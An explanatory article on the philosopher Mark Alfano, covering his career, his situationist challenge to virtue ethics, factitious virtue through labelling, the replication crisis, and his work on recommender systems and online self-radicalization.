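# Mark Alfano: from moral psychology to the philosophy of digital technology

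## Who is Mark Alfano, and what path did his career take?

Mark Alfano is an American philosopher at Macquarie University in Sydney. He became known in the early 2010s for his work on whether people have stable virtues such as honesty and courage. Since about 2017, much of his research has been on online networks and the software that selects what people see on them.

His main field is moral psychology, the study of how people actually form moral judgements, motives and character, which draws on philosophy and psychology. Much of his early writing is about virtue ethics, the family of ethical theories that start from good character traits, not from rules or consequences. Virtue epistemology is the parallel approach to knowledge, which starts from good intellectual traits such as open-mindedness or from reliable abilities such as sharp eyesight. Most of his recent projects are in social epistemology,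 the study of how knowledge and belief depend on other people, institutions and networks. A recommender system is software that predicts what a user will engage with and suggests it next, like the column of videos YouTube shows beside the one playing.

Alfano entered the discussion of recommender systems with two papers. In 2018 he published "Technological seduction and self-radicalization" with J. Adam Carter and Marc Cheong, about how a technology can lead its users further into a belief or a course of action. The Philosopher's Annual chose it as one of the ten best philosophy papers of that year. In 2020 he published a study of YouTube's recommendations in *Synthese* with Carter, Colin Klein and two others. Both papers connect fairly directly to moral psychology. If small features of people's surroundings shape what they do, a list of suggested videos is one such feature, and a very large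 number of people see one every day.

Alfano is a full professor. Macquarie University (2025) announced a fellowship for "Professor Mark Alfano" in July 2025, and the official record of the award, the Australian Research Council's *Building robust networks of trust in the Anthropocene*, also lists him as a professor. The biographies on his Macquarie staff profile and his own website (Alfano, *About*) still list him as an associate professor, but both seem to be old.

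### Training and first posts, 2005–2015

The dates of Alfano's degrees and posts come from his CV of early 2020. He earned an A.B. in philosophy at Princeton in 2005 and a Ph.D. in philosophy at the Graduate Center of the City University of New York in 2011. His first papers, in 2007 and 2009, were on standard problems in the theory of knowledge and in ethics. By 2011 he had turned to character, with an article subtitled "Why virtue ethics seems plausible (even if it isn't)". He was already close to experimental work in 2010, when he gave a talk in Kyoto on social cues in the public good game, a laboratory game in which each player decides how much to pay into a common pot.

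He spent 2011–12 at the Notre Dame Institute for Advanced Study, a residential research centre in Indiana, on a project called "Factitious Virtue". This is his term for virtue-like conduct that arises and persists because others call a person virtuous and the person comes to live up to it. The project was a response to situationism, the claim that small features of a situation, such as background sounds and smells, the presence of bystanders, and mood, explain much behaviour that we credit to character. Alfano finished his first book there, *Character as Moral Fiction* (2013), in which he accepts much of the situationist evidence but still argues for attributing virtues to people.

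Alfano then spent 2012–13 as a postdoc at Princeton, at the Woodrow Wilson School and the Center for Human Values. While there he lectured on placebo effects and informed consent, which he later turned into an article for the *American Journal of Bioethics*. Placebo effects resemble factitious virtue in that people's expectations help bring about the result.

In 2013 he became an assistant professor at the University of Oregon, where he began to work routinely with psychologists. He sat on the dissertation committees of four doctoral students in psychology. He and Christina Karns won a grant to study the role of the heart and the brain in virtuous motivation. With two other colleagues he presented a poster on "becoming what you are called", an idea close to factitious virtue in a form that psychologists can test. J. August Skorburg, then a graduate student in philosophy at Oregon, did an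 independent study with him in 2015 and became a regular co-author. They later wrote about whether character and knowledge might depend on, or even partly consist of, things outside the individual.

Alfano's main project at Oregon was on intellectual humility, roughly the readiness to recognise the limits of what one knows. Fuller Theological Seminary paid for it with backing from the John Templeton Foundation, a large American charity that funds research on character and religion. According to the University of Oregon's *Mark Alfano Awarded Grant to Study the Virtue of Intellectual Humility*, the team would study both what humility is like in practice and what it ought to be. Alfano led the project with Daniel Lapsley and Paul Stey of Notre Dame, and Brian Robinson and Markus Christen collaborated. In 2017 the team published a questionnaire that measures intellectual humility along several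 dimensions.

Alfano's interest in technology began at least three years before his first job at a technical university. In June 2012 he gave a talk on "moral technology" and environmentally friendly behaviour. By 2013 he was giving talks on a project with Andrew Higgins and Jacob Levernier that mined the text of obituaries to find out what communities value, so he was using computational methods on large bodies of text before he applied them to social media. He also wrote a 2013 chapter with Christen and Lapsley on the ethics of "morality mining", in which data-mining is directed at people's moral identity.

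### Delft and the move to online networks, 2015–2020

That job was at Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands, where Alfano was associate professor of ethics and philosophy of technology from 2015 to 2020. His teaching changed at once. He had offered courses on the emotions, consequentialism and "Naturalizing virtue" at Oregon, but at Delft he taught ethics to engineers and applied mathematicians and repeatedly ran one-day modules on scientific integrity. He also taught a course on "IT & values" for three years, starting in 2016–17. In his last year there he offered doctoral students a course called "Moral psychology and technology".

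From 2017 to 2020 he also held a professorial fellowship at Australian Catholic University, alongside the Delft post. The grants in his 2020 CV come from funders in both countries and in several others:

| Years | Project | Funder | Amount |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2013–15 | Intellectual humility: The elusive virtue | John Templeton Foundation | US$251,745 |
| 2015–17 | Giving from the heart | John Templeton Foundation | US$190,000 |
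| 2016 | Moral Technology | Congressi Stefano Franscini Fund | 31,500 Swiss francs |
| 2017 | Constructive public discourse on social media | Dutch institute for research on information technology | €25,000 |
| 2017–19 | Scaffolding the media for intellectually humble discourse | John Templeton Foundation | US$250,000 |
| 2018 | Micro-targeting and local elections | Netherlands Ministry of the Interior | €35,000 |
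| 2018 | Explanation and understanding in the age of algorithms | Center for Interdisciplinary Studies, Bielefeld | €10,000 |
| 2018–19 | Moral molecules: How new values are created | Toyota Foundation | ¥6,200,000 |
| 2019–20 | Challenging the use of masculinity in extremist recruitment | State of Victoria | A$88,717 |
| 2019–22 | Trust in a social and digital world | Australian Research Council | A$300,000 |
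| 2020–22 | Social virtue epistemology | John Templeton Foundation | A$1,382,150 |

Six of Alfano's nine grants from 2016 onward have a technology or medium in their titles, but neither of his two earlier grants does. This is decent evidence of when his attention shifted, but weaker evidence of why, because researchers apply for the funding that is available, and after 2016 a good deal of it was for work on fake news.

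In the 2017 "Scaffolding the media" project, Alfano continued to study intellectual humility, but now looked at the networks through which people get information. A University of Connecticut programme on humility in public life chose the team as one of ten from 110 applicants. (Alfano puts the funding at $250,000, somewhat above the range of $160,000 to $225,000 in UConn's *10 Projects, 1 Audacious Goal*.) According to the project summary in Humility and Conviction in Public Life's *Global Research Projects*, people who learn from online sources remain vulnerable even when they try to be humble, because the shape of the network can mislead them without their noticing. A questionnaire about individuals cannot detect this, so the team planned to map who passes information to whom in online arguments about religion, science and politics. Alfano's partners were Bettina Speckmann, a computer scientist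 at Eindhoven University of Technology, and Scott Cunningham of Delft.

The philosopher Emily Sullivan worked with him at Delft as a postdoctoral researcher from 2017 to 2019. He, Sullivan and the Dutch computer scientists wrote two papers on "social epistemic networks", the patterns of who gets information from whom.

Colin Klein became Alfano's most regular Australian collaborator. The podcast Better Things introduces Klein as a philosopher of science at the Australian National University who focuses on neuroscience, computation and the evolution of cognition. Their joint project, "Trust in a social and digital world", ran from July 2019 to July 2022. The Australian Research Council's entry for it, *Trust in a social and digital world* (2021), gives its value as A$330,000, which includes the ten per cent goods and services tax, while Alfano gives the pre-tax figure of A$300,000. The project's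 stated aim was to work out how individuals should distribute their trust when the people and sources around them may be unreliable or hostile.

Alfano and Klein's *Trust in a Social and Digital World* (2019), a collection of short papers they edited at the start of the project, brought several of these people together. Sullivan contributed a piece on when sharing information online counts as testifying to it, and J. Adam Carter contributed one on the vices of distrust. Carter is an epistemologist at the University of Glasgow and a co-author of both papers on recommender systems. Marc Cheong, the third author of the 2018 paper, works on information systems and digital ethics at the University of Melbourne. He has supplied computing expertise for more than one part of Alfano's work, including the part on Nietzsche.

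### Macquarie since 2020

Alfano moved to Macquarie in 2020 as an associate professor, bringing the largest grant in the table. It was worth about US$924,000 at the exchange rate of the time and covered 33 months. He shared it with two psychologists at New York University, Jay Van Bavel and Philip Pärnamets. According to the project description in Daily Nous' *Philosophy & Psychology Team Win Million-Dollar Grant for Work on Intellectual Humility* (2020), most research on humility concerns individual traits or disagreement between equals, yet people's deepest disagreements tend to be with those outside their own group. Someone may defer to friends and allies but dismiss everyone else, which the team called "smug tribalism that masquerades as genuine humility". They proposed to study personal dispositions together with the social structures that support or undermine them, and named the new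 field social virtue epistemology. It combines virtue epistemology, on which Alfano had been publishing since 2012, with the network research of his Delft years.

He has kept to this combination in a second project with Klein, which runs from February 2024 to February 2027. According to Macquarie University's *Trust and Distrust in Social Epistemic Networks*, the project is about how "epistemic vices", or bad intellectual traits, relate to people's acceptance of misinformation.

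The fellowship that Macquarie announced in 2025 is a Future Fellowship, a four-year award from the Australian Research Council. It began on 23 February 2026 and was worth A$1,258,732 when announced. Alfano intends to collect social media posts about global warming from several countries, identify clusters of climate sceptics and of anti-immigrant sentiment, trace how the language of trust and distrust changes within the network, and then propose interventions. The council classifies the project primarily under philosophy, with epistemology and philosophical psychology as secondary fields, and lists no computing field. According to the record, the project will study both individuals with traits such as closed-mindedness and society with its "geometries of trust and distrust". In March 2026 Alfano advertised for a lecturer to take over his teaching for four years and help with the research.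 The duties include agent-based modelling, in which a computer simulates many individuals who follow simple rules and influence one another.

Alfano has also worked on generative AI, though on a smaller scale so far. His publication list, *Articles & Chapters*, includes a 2025 paper with Michał Klincewicz and Amir Ebrahimi Fard on "slopaganda", their word for propaganda that exploits generative AI. PhilPeople, a directory of philosophers, lists another 2025 paper, with Olya Kudina and Brian Ballsun-Stanton, on large language models as an aid to "proleptic" reasoning, which means anticipating and answering objections. Macquarie University's *Our people* lists, among the research of its ethics centre, a thesis on AI-generated disinformation in Bangladesh that he is supervising with his Macquarie colleague Neil Levy.

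### Nietzsche and the emotions

Alfano has also worked on Friedrich Nietzsche since graduate school. He published his first article on Nietzsche in 2010 and a monograph, *Nietzsche's Moral Psychology*, with Cambridge University Press in 2019. A chapter on Nietzsche's view of humility and modesty followed in 2025. Alfano also wrote a textbook, *Moral Psychology: An Introduction* (2016), and edits The Moral Psychology of the Emotions, a Rowman & Littlefield series in which each volume covers a single emotion or attitude. Thirteen volumes had come out by early 2020, including ones on forgiveness, anger and hope.

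Alfano's research on Nietzsche overlaps with his other work. He reads Nietzsche partly with software, and in 2019 he and Cheong introduced a special issue of the *Journal of Nietzsche Studies* that used a digital tool for searching the philosopher's writings. His 2015 article "How one becomes what one is called" examines how traits in Nietzsche relate to the words for them. He had already based his account of factitious virtue in *Character as Moral Fiction* on the relation between traits and the words for them.

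## What does Character as Moral Fiction argue, and did critics accept it?

In *Character as Moral Fiction*, Alfano argues that most people lack the kind of virtues that Aristotle and his modern followers describe, but that we should often call them virtuous anyway. He applies both claims to moral traits such as honesty and to intellectual ones such as creativity. The philosopher Neera Badhwar, reviewing the book in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, rejected the first claim and thought the second original but overstated. Five years after the book came out, Alfano conceded that much of the psychology behind the first claim had failed to replicate.

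### The situationist challenge

Alfano took the challenge over from John Doris and Gilbert Harman, two American philosophers who began using social psychology against virtue ethics in the late 1990s. His own version, which he worked out in his dissertation, *Factitious Virtue* (2011), and then in the book, comes to roughly this:

1. A person with a virtue responds to the reasons that go with it in a wide range of circumstances. A generous person, for instance, notices when others need help and gives it.
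2. We can therefore use virtues to explain what people do and, to some extent, to predict it.
3. Almost anyone can be virtuous.
4. In experiments, most people's conduct changes a great deal with things that give them no reason to act either way, such as a smell, a noise or a passing mood.
5. So most people lack virtues in the sense of premise 1, and virtue ethicists cannot keep premises 1, 2 and 3 together.

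Alice Isen and Paula Levin ran one of the best-known experiments of this kind in 1972. They left a dime in the coin return of some public telephones but not others, and as each caller walked away, a woman working with them dropped a folder of papers. Of the 16 callers who had found a dime, 14 helped her pick the papers up, compared with one of the 25 who had not.

A year later John Darley and Daniel Batson asked 40 students at Princeton Theological Seminary to walk to another building and give a short talk, in some cases on the parable of the Good Samaritan. They told some students they were late, some they were just on time and some they had a few minutes to spare. On the way each student passed a man slumped in a doorway, coughing and groaning. Among those with time to spare, 63% offered help, compared with 45% of those who were on time and 10% of those who were late. The subject of the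 talk made no significant difference. Cascade, a University of Oregon magazine, used this experiment to introduce Alfano's field in *Virtue & Vice*, an interview with him.

The dime is the harder case for virtue ethics. A student who is late has some reason to keep walking, since people are waiting, and a virtue ethicist can say that he gave in to pressure. But finding a dime isn't even a bad reason to help a stranger. Alfano thinks influences like this are the real problem, because virtue ethicists' account of how people come to act has no place for them. He suggests that many such influences work through attention, as when noise and bad moods narrow it and people miss what they would otherwise respond to.

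Some virtue ethicists reply that virtue is a rare ideal, so we should expect most people to fall short. Alfano answers that this gives up premise 3. In a later chapter, *Can People Be Virtuous?*, he adds that nearly everyone wants to be virtuous, so if very few people manage it, that is fairly strong evidence that it can't be done. Doris's own proposal was to divide traits much more finely, so that courage under rifle fire and courage under artillery fire might count as two different traits. Alfano accepts that people may well have such traits but doubts that they are very admirable, since it is faint praise to call someone, for example, loyal to his male friends.

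Badhwar thinks the experiments show much less than Alfano claims. Pleasant smells and good moods may make it easier for people to act on reasons they already have. A loud lawnmower stops people from helping, but it would also stop them from working, and nobody concludes from this that most people can't work. She points out that a kind person does not help every time it would be easy, because answering so many worthy appeals would leave no time for anything else.

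Badhwar's point about the burden of helping seems right, so a single failure to help tells us little about anyone. But it doesn't explain the dime result, because helping was equally burdensome in both groups. If the dime only made it easier to act on an existing reason, then just one person in 25 acted on that reason without it. Badhwar also appeals to what anyone from a normal family knows about other people. Alfano answers that we tend to see people in similar situations, trust first impressions and look for evidence that confirms them, so we would believe in stable traits whether or not they existed.

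### Factitious virtue

According to Alfano's website, the book advises that the challenge be "co-opted, not resisted". If small cues strongly affect conduct, people can choose the cues. Alfano calls such methods "moral technology", and the one he develops furthest is telling people that they have a virtue.

Suppose someone publicly calls a woman honest just after she has done something honest. She starts to think of herself as honest and to believe that others expect honesty from her. She wants to live up to both, so she behaves honestly more often, which gives people grounds to repeat the label. This works only if the label is plausible and she correctly understands what honesty is. A crooked politician who is called honest may only conclude that the speaker is easy to fool. Alfano advises against labelling people with vices.

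His evidence includes a study by Miller, Brickman and Bolen (1975), *Attribution versus persuasion as a means for modifying behavior*, which compared three groups of fifth graders. Adults repeatedly told one group that they were neat and tidy people, and another that they should be. The third group got no treatment. The children who were told that they were tidy improved considerably more than the others.

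According to a summary by Cass (2014), before the eight days of treatment, 15% of the children in the "you are tidy" class put their waste paper in the bin when asked to, compared with 16% in the "you should be tidy" class and 20% in the untreated class. Two weeks after the treatment, the "you are tidy" class had kept its gains, while the "you should be tidy" class was slightly below the untreated one. But only one class received each treatment, so differences between the classes or their teachers could explain part of the result. In a second study, second graders did better at maths after repeatedly hearing that they were good at it or keen on it. Plain rewards for solving problems also worked well.

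There is also some evidence that moral labels, and not only labels like "tidy", affect behaviour. The philosopher Christian Miller describes several experiments in *Should You Tell Everyone They're Honest?* (Nautilus, 2018). In one, Angelo Strenta and William DeJong told some participants that they were kind and thoughtful, and a few minutes later an actor dropped 500 computer punch cards. The labelled participants picked up 163.5 cards on average, compared with 84.4 for people who had received no label.

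Alfano defends labelling by comparing it to placebos. A patient who takes a sugar pill at first has no good evidence for her belief that she will feel better, but once the belief has made her feel better, it is true and she has evidence for it. Labelling someone honest follows the same pattern, so Alfano argues that there is nothing wrong with the belief as a belief. He calls the resulting trait "factitious" because the label brings it about, which makes it neither a fact that people discover nor a plain fiction.

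### From moral to intellectual virtue

Alfano extended the challenge to knowledge in *Expanding the Situationist Challenge to Responsibilist Virtue Epistemology* (2012). Responsibilists are virtue epistemologists who model intellectual virtues, such as curiosity, open-mindedness and intellectual courage, on moral ones. In the version Alfano attacks, a true belief counts as knowledge only if the believer reached and kept it through such virtues. He argues that this definition cannot be right if most people lack the virtues but still know a good deal. He takes it as obvious that people have this knowledge, so he concludes that responsibilists must revise or drop the definition.

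In one of Alfano's examples, people must fix a candle to a wall using only a few household objects. Badhwar reports that 13% of an ordinary group solved the puzzle, compared with 75% of a group that the experimenters had first put in a good mood. Alfano concludes that most people have creativity-in-a-good-mood rather than creativity. Badhwar replies that some people solved the puzzle without any help from their mood, so they must have relied on something else. Badhwar adds that most people are good at solving problems in their own work, where the task itself often puts them in a good mood.

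Reliabilists, the other main school, count any dependable way of forming true beliefs as an intellectual virtue, including good eyesight and sound inference. In a chapter of Abrol Fairweather's collection *Virtue Epistemology Naturalized* (2014), Alfano challenges their view of inference but not of eyesight. His main evidence is a series of experiments by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman.

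Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described a woman called Linda, who is 31, single and outspoken, studied philosophy, and cared a great deal about discrimination as a student. Participants then ranked eight statements about her by probability, including that she is a bank teller and that she is a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. The second can't be more probable than the first, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Yet 89% of people without statistical training ranked the second higher, and so did 85% of people with training.

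Tversky and Kahneman then tried to eliminate the mistake. When they removed all but the two statements, 85% of people still made it. When they put the correct argument next to a bad one (Linda resembles a feminist more than she resembles a bank teller), 65% preferred the bad one. When people could win $10 by betting on the right statement, the error rate fell to 56%. Doctors who answered similar questions about symptoms did no better, although they quickly corrected themselves when someone pointed out the error.

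People seem to judge probability here by resemblance. Alfano argues that if such rules of thumb are not virtues, most people know very little by inference, and if they are, reliabilists have to explain how they can be reliable. Reliabilists could reply that these rules work well enough in ordinary life and fail mainly in puzzles that psychologists design. In the same collection, Fairweather and Carlos Montemayor similarly point to inferences that people handle well, such as those they need for grammar and conversation. Alfano answers that people do not restrict their rules of thumb to the cases where they work.

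The Linda experiments are a rather different kind of evidence from the dime studies. Nobody's mood or surroundings changed, and most people made the same mistake in version after version. If anything, this suggests a stable but bad intellectual trait. Alfano himself notes part of the difference, which is that people in the Linda studies knowingly reason from resemblance, whereas people who help after finding a dime do not mention their mood.

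Other epistemologists quickly took up the challenge, and in 2017 Alfano and Fairweather edited a volume of responses. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Epistemic Situationism*, most of the contributors did not dispute that people think better or worse depending on the situation, but they disagreed about whether this undermines virtue epistemology. Alfano's own chapter, *Epistemic situationism* (2017), defends the view that too few people have intellectual virtues for knowledge to require them.

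### Is factitious virtue real, honest and lasting?

Badhwar observes that someone with factitious honesty acts to protect her self-image and meet other people's expectations, while an honest person in Aristotle's sense cares about honesty itself. Alfano can accept this, since he never says that labelling produces Aristotelian virtue, a claim that would contradict the first half of his book. He might add that labelled people are not always worried about their reputation. In his Cascade interview, he imagines one thinking, "I am a generous person. That's a natural thing for me to do." But this person is still thinking about herself rather than the person who needs the money, so Badhwar's distinction stands. Labelling can still lead people to behave better, which matters a good deal to those they deal with.

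Christian Miller, in an essay that does not discuss Alfano, worries mainly about deception. Someone who labels people in this way has to sound sincere when calling them honest, despite believing they are not. The labeler also has to hope that they never learn about the technique, because praise loses its force once people suspect a motive. Miller, Brickman and Bolen similarly say that the technique works because telling children they are tidy "disguises persuasive intent".

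The best available defence is again the comparison with placebos. Christian Miller himself grants that anyone who accepts placebos in medical trials should accept labelling too, unless there is some relevant difference between them. One difference is that people in a trial normally know they may get a placebo and agree to it, while nobody asks for consent before giving a compliment. Alfano's argument that the belief comes true also doesn't settle the matter, because a speaker can mislead someone with a statement that later turns out to be correct. His advice to praise people just after they have acted well is easier to defend, because "that was honest of you" is then true, and "you're an honest person" is more an exaggeration than a lie.

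There is little evidence that the effect lasts. The punch-card test came within minutes of the label, and the follow-up on the tidy children came after two weeks. Miller knows of no study that follows labelled people for months or years. Alfano's account suggests that the effect should last as long as other people keep up their expectations, which is one reason Badhwar calls factitious virtue unstable. She adds that parents and teachers have always told children that they are kind and honest. If labelling worked as well as Alfano thinks, most adults should already have factitious virtue, and he would not have found so little virtuous conduct. He could reply that parents do this haphazardly and often call children lazy or selfish too. The point about parents and teachers is still probably her best objection, because it uses his own evidence against him.

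### The replication problem

Badhwar described the experiments in the book as "well-replicated", and few philosophers would have disagreed in 2013. Psychologists then began repeating well-known studies on a large scale, and many of the results did not replicate. Two teams had already tried to repeat the dime experiment in the 1970s and found no effect.

Alfano responded with *A plague on both your houses* (2018). In the book he had written that virtue ethics rests on "a foundation of sand". He now applied the same phrase to the evidence against virtue ethics, and included his own book among the works that had relied on that evidence. He wrote that the studies that should have worried virtue ethicists most, in which trivial features of a situation outweigh character, "replicate either poorly or not at all". He also criticized most defenders of virtue for not checking the studies and instead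 adjusting their theories until no evidence could count against them.

This amounts to giving up much of the support for premise 4. Alfano still thinks situations matter more than traits, but for a different reason. He cites research on eight features of situations, including whether there is a job to do, whether someone might blame you and whether a potential partner is present. In that research, situations account for 24 to 74% of the variation in people's behaviour and broad personality traits for 3 to 18%. But all eight features give people reasons to act, good or bad. So people do respond to reasons, much as virtue ethicists assume, and the open question is which reasons they give too much or too little weight.

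He does not say whether the labelling studies hold up under the same scrutiny. He criticises Christian Miller's 2015 book on character for relying on studies from the 1970s and 1980s with as few as 20 people in each group. The labelling experiments with the tidy children and the punch cards are from the same period, 1975 and 1981. They may well hold up, and the tidiness experiment at least tested repeated treatment over days rather than a single cue. But the positive half of Character as Moral Fiction now needs new experiments about as much as the negative half does.

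Alfano proposes that philosophers work with psychologists to define particular virtues and vices, build and test measures of them, and see how well those measures predict what people think and do. He gives the 2017 intellectual humility questionnaire as a first attempt.

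## How did he come to write about digital technology, and what does he argue?

Alfano used the word "technology" well before he wrote about YouTube, but at first he mostly meant ways of getting people to behave better, such as telling them that they are honest. After the 2012 talk on moral technology, his CV lists another, "The obligation to employ moral technology", from May 2014 in Zurich. He came to digital systems separately, through data about what people value.

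### Mining data for values

Alfano wrote the opening chapter of Rahman and Ramos's *Ethical Data Mining Applications for Socio-Economic Development* (2013) with Markus Christen, Daniel Lapsley and Endre Bangerter. It is about "morality mining", which means searching data for information about people's moral values or abilities. A researcher might, for instance, compare people's reputations on LinkedIn with whether they break the rules at work. The four authors expected governments and companies to want such information, and thought it might be easier to misuse than records of what people buy. One of their worries was that personalised news sites could give readers biased information tailored to their moral psychology.

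They took another worry from the philosopher Ian Hacking, who pointed out that people, unlike most things scientists study, react to theories about themselves. Researchers who study people's morality may therefore change it, possibly for the worse. Factitious virtue works in much the same way, except that someone causes the change on purpose.

Alfano's obituary project with Andrew Higgins and Jacob Levernier was itself a kind of morality mining. They chose obituaries because these are short and meant to sum up a life, so relatives include only what they find most important or expect the community to admire. *Identifying Virtues and Values Through Obituary Data-Mining* (2018) contains three studies, covering local papers, the *New York Times* and a much larger set of local obituaries. According to a companion chapter, *Mapping Human Values*, the team labelled the obituaries by hand in the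 first two studies and partly automated the third. In an early draft of that chapter, they present the work as an aid to social marketing, which uses marketers' methods of persuasion for purposes other than selling things.

People tend to speak well of the dead, so obituaries are better evidence of what a community praises than of how its members behave. This limitation matters little for studying values, and others have studied values in far larger sets of obituaries, as Markowitz (2025) did in *An exploration of basic human values in 38 million obituaries*.

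### Character outside the person

In his 2013 book, Alfano suggested that factitious virtue exists "in the interstices between the person and her world". He and J. August Skorburg later called this model "highly speculative" and tried to make it more precise. Their chapter *The Embedded and Extended Character Hypotheses* was online as a draft by December 2014 and came out in 2016.

Alfano and Skorburg say that character is embedded if it depends heavily on things outside the person, and extended if some of those things are actually part of it. Extension is harder to defend, because a cause of something need not be part of it. To tell the two apart, they use the philosopher Orestis Palermos's test for continuing feedback. They count a case as extension if two people, or a person and a thing, keep changing how each other works about equally, and as only embedding if the influence runs mainly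 one way.

They think close friends pass the test. Each friend wants the other's good opinion, and before acting, imagines what the other would say, correcting that mental picture when the real friend disagrees. Their example of embedding is stereotype threat, in which Black students do worse on an exam when they fear confirming a stereotype about their intelligence. This is embedding because one student's marks hardly affect the stereotype, though it affects the student a good deal.

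The chapter also uses an early example from social media, Justin Bieber, who then had over 52 million Twitter followers, about 7% of all users. His tweets had some influence on what other people tweeted about, but Twitter influenced him far more, so this too is at most embedding. A personalised feed is arguably a closer case, since a person's clicks strongly affect what they see next.

### The 2017 blog post

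Alfano turned to recommender systems in March 2017 with a blog post, *Youtube self-radicalization as a bespoke transformative experience*. The philosopher L. A. Paul had written about transformative experiences, which change someone's personality or values. The usual examples are dramatic, like going to war or having a child. Alfano points out that such changes can also be slow, as when someone moves to a new town and ends up supporting the local football team, though they once despised the sport. He thinks a series of YouTube suggestions can gradually turn people into extremists.

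Alfano blames the practice of optimising recommender systems for engagement. Engineers usually design these systems to maximise the likelihood that a user will click on, like or comment on an item, which is at best loosely related to whether the item is true or reliable. He compares YouTube to Fox News and talk radio, which he believes radicalised many older Americans, and worries that YouTube can do this faster and tailor it to each viewer. But if talk radio radicalised people without personalisation, it is unclear how much the algorithm adds, and the post contains no data that could settle this.

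Platforms also don't optimise only for engagement, as Brown (2026) points out in *Recommended Selves*. In a simplified ranking formula that Brown takes from other researchers, a post gains up to ten points for the probability that the user will share it and up to three for the probability that they will comment. It loses up to ten if it is probably clickbait and up to seven if it is probably low-quality news. Everything that raises a post's score is still a form of engagement, so Alfano would need to qualify his complaint but not withdraw it.

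### Technological seduction

The full account came a year later, from Alfano, Carter and Cheong, in *Technological Seduction and Self-Radicalization* (2018). They start from a remark by John Forrester, in a book on psychoanalysis, that seduction begins with the message "I know what you're thinking." In their version it has four steps:

1. The seducer says, "I know what you're thinking."
2. The other person accepts this.
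3. The seducer suggests that they do something.
4. The other person agrees.

The first step can be self-fulfilling, because people find out what they think partly by hearing others attribute thoughts to them and agreeing. The paper cites *Character as Moral Fiction*, among other works, for this claim. The mechanism is close to the one behind factitious virtue, except that a man might come to see himself as someone who worries about immigrants rather than as honest. In the book, Alfano wanted people to choose their labels carefully, but here there may be nobody doing so.

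A website can act as a seducer without any such sentence if its design implies something about what its users think. In top-down seduction, designers impose the same categories on everyone. In August 2017, the conservative news site The Daily Caller had a menu called "The Issues" with only three entries: defense, education and energy. The first story under "defense" was about an army howitzer with "covfefe" stamped on its gun. People tend to treat what is in front of them as all there is, so a reader may accept that these three are the issues that matter.

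That example is fairly harmless, but the paper's examples from Breitbart, another right-wing site, are less so. In October 2017 Breitbart had a "Black Crime" tag with six stories under it, and no tag for white crime. Alfano and colleagues also used a method from the obituary project to map the most important tags on Breitbart's 2016 stories, linking tags that appeared on the same story. They did the same for the *Huffington Post* and a news section of the American public broadcaster NPR. Topics such as Mexican cartels, Muslim immigrants and threats to gun ownership dominated Breitbart's map. The other two covered some of the same events in less threatening terms, along with much else, including attacks on gay people's rights and NASA's exploration of the solar system.

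The maps show that these sites present very different pictures of the world, but not that readers adopt those pictures. Many people presumably choose Breitbart because they already agree with it. To tell whether a site changes its readers' beliefs, researchers would need to know what readers believed before they started visiting it.

In bottom-up seduction, the suggestions come from data about the user and similar users, so no designer has to intend any particular message. A search engine suggests queries as someone types and then ranks the answers. When the team typed "why are women" into Google in the Netherlands in June 2017, one suggestion was "why are women so mean", and many of the posts Google returned for that query were misogynistic. Alfano thinks of reasoning as asking and answering a series of questions, each of which depends on earlier answers. If that is right, a system that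 supplies both the question and the answer leaves the user with little reasoning to do, and any mistake affects later questions.

The paper's main example starts with someone who is interested in alternative energy and types "alt". Google suggests "alt right", and the person clicks on it out of curiosity. They choose the top result, an eleven-minute video from *The Atlantic* about the white nationalist Richard Spencer. YouTube then automatically plays an Al Jazeera interview with Spencer, followed by a video celebrating his appearance before a hostile audience at Texas A&M University, posted by a white supremacist account called Demography is Destiny.

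The example uses a real search but a hypothetical person. Two of the three videos come from established news organisations, and the example stops before anyone encourages the viewer to do anything. Philosophers of science would call this a how-possibly explanation, which shows one way something could happen but not how often it does.

Alfano and colleagues sometimes make stronger claims. They write that some participants in the 2017 white supremacist rally in Charlottesville seem to have followed precisely these steps, and cite an online article about how YouTube's recommendations connect the American far right. But links between videos don't by themselves show what any of the marchers watched. Alfano and colleagues also think it "highly likely" that top-down seduction influenced some voters in the 2016 presidential election, though they have even less evidence for this. Alfano and others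 later collected their own data on YouTube's recommendations.

### Attractors and feedback loops

The paper describes both kinds of seduction using dynamical systems theory, the mathematics of how systems change over time. A dynamical model consists of quantities that describe a system's state and a rule for how they change. An attractor is a state, or set of states, that the system moves towards from nearby states. If rain that falls anywhere in a valley ends up in the same lake, the lake is an attractor and the valley is its basin of attraction.

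Feedback loops can create attractors. Someone who watches a far-right video gets similar suggestions, and watching those makes the next suggestions even more similar. In another loop, regular readers of a site like Breitbart learn to trust it and distrust other sites, so they become less open to anything that might change their minds.

Alfano and colleagues consider three ways to escape. People can ignore online news, but then they are uninformed. They can pick several good sources, but this works only if the sources are independent, which is hard to check. Or they can look for stories through a search engine, but this exposes them to bottom-up seduction instead. Alfano and colleagues conclude that almost everyone would need a lot of luck to avoid both kinds of attractor. This may be true of mild bias but can't be true of extremism, since most people who read news online don't become extremists.

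The authors use the mathematics as an analogy. They don't choose variables for YouTube or Breitbart, write down a rule for how those variables change, or estimate anything from data. A real model might track how much of a person's viewing is extremist and how that affects the next suggestions. Researchers could then calculate how far someone has to drift before the system pulls them in, and whether a small change to the software would prevent it. The analogy is still useful because it explains how people with quite different starting points could end up in the same place without anyone planning it.

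One of the paper's proposals is to measure attractors by looking for pages with far more links leading in than out. This test is rough, because a group of videos that all recommend one another could hold viewers just as well, even though each has plenty of links leading out.

### Remedies and responsibility

To counter bottom-up seduction, the paper proposes that search engines and recommender systems return more varied results and stop suggesting queries after a few in a row, at least until the user takes a break. Companies could also monitor their systems for attractors. Since some attractors are harmless or good, a team of computer scientists, social scientists and humanists would check them for hate speech and material likely to radicalise people. The company could then push such content down the rankings or remove it from search results.

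To counter top-down seduction, the authors recommend international design standards, which require designers to find out what users need and test whether a site provides it. They think Breitbart's "Black Crime" tag violates one of these standards. But the standards mostly concern whether a site suits its users, and regular Breitbart readers may be happy with the tag.

The authors doubt that guidance will do much about designers who mean harm, whom the computer scientist Joanna Bryson calls "evil programmers". Advice on how to inform readers well helps only people who want to do so. For other designers, the authors look to regulation with large fines, citing as a precedent the European Union's data protection law, which allows fines of up to 4% of a company's annual turnover. They admit that harmful design differs from misuse of data. Fining a news site for how it classifies stories would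 also raise questions of press freedom that data protection mostly does not.

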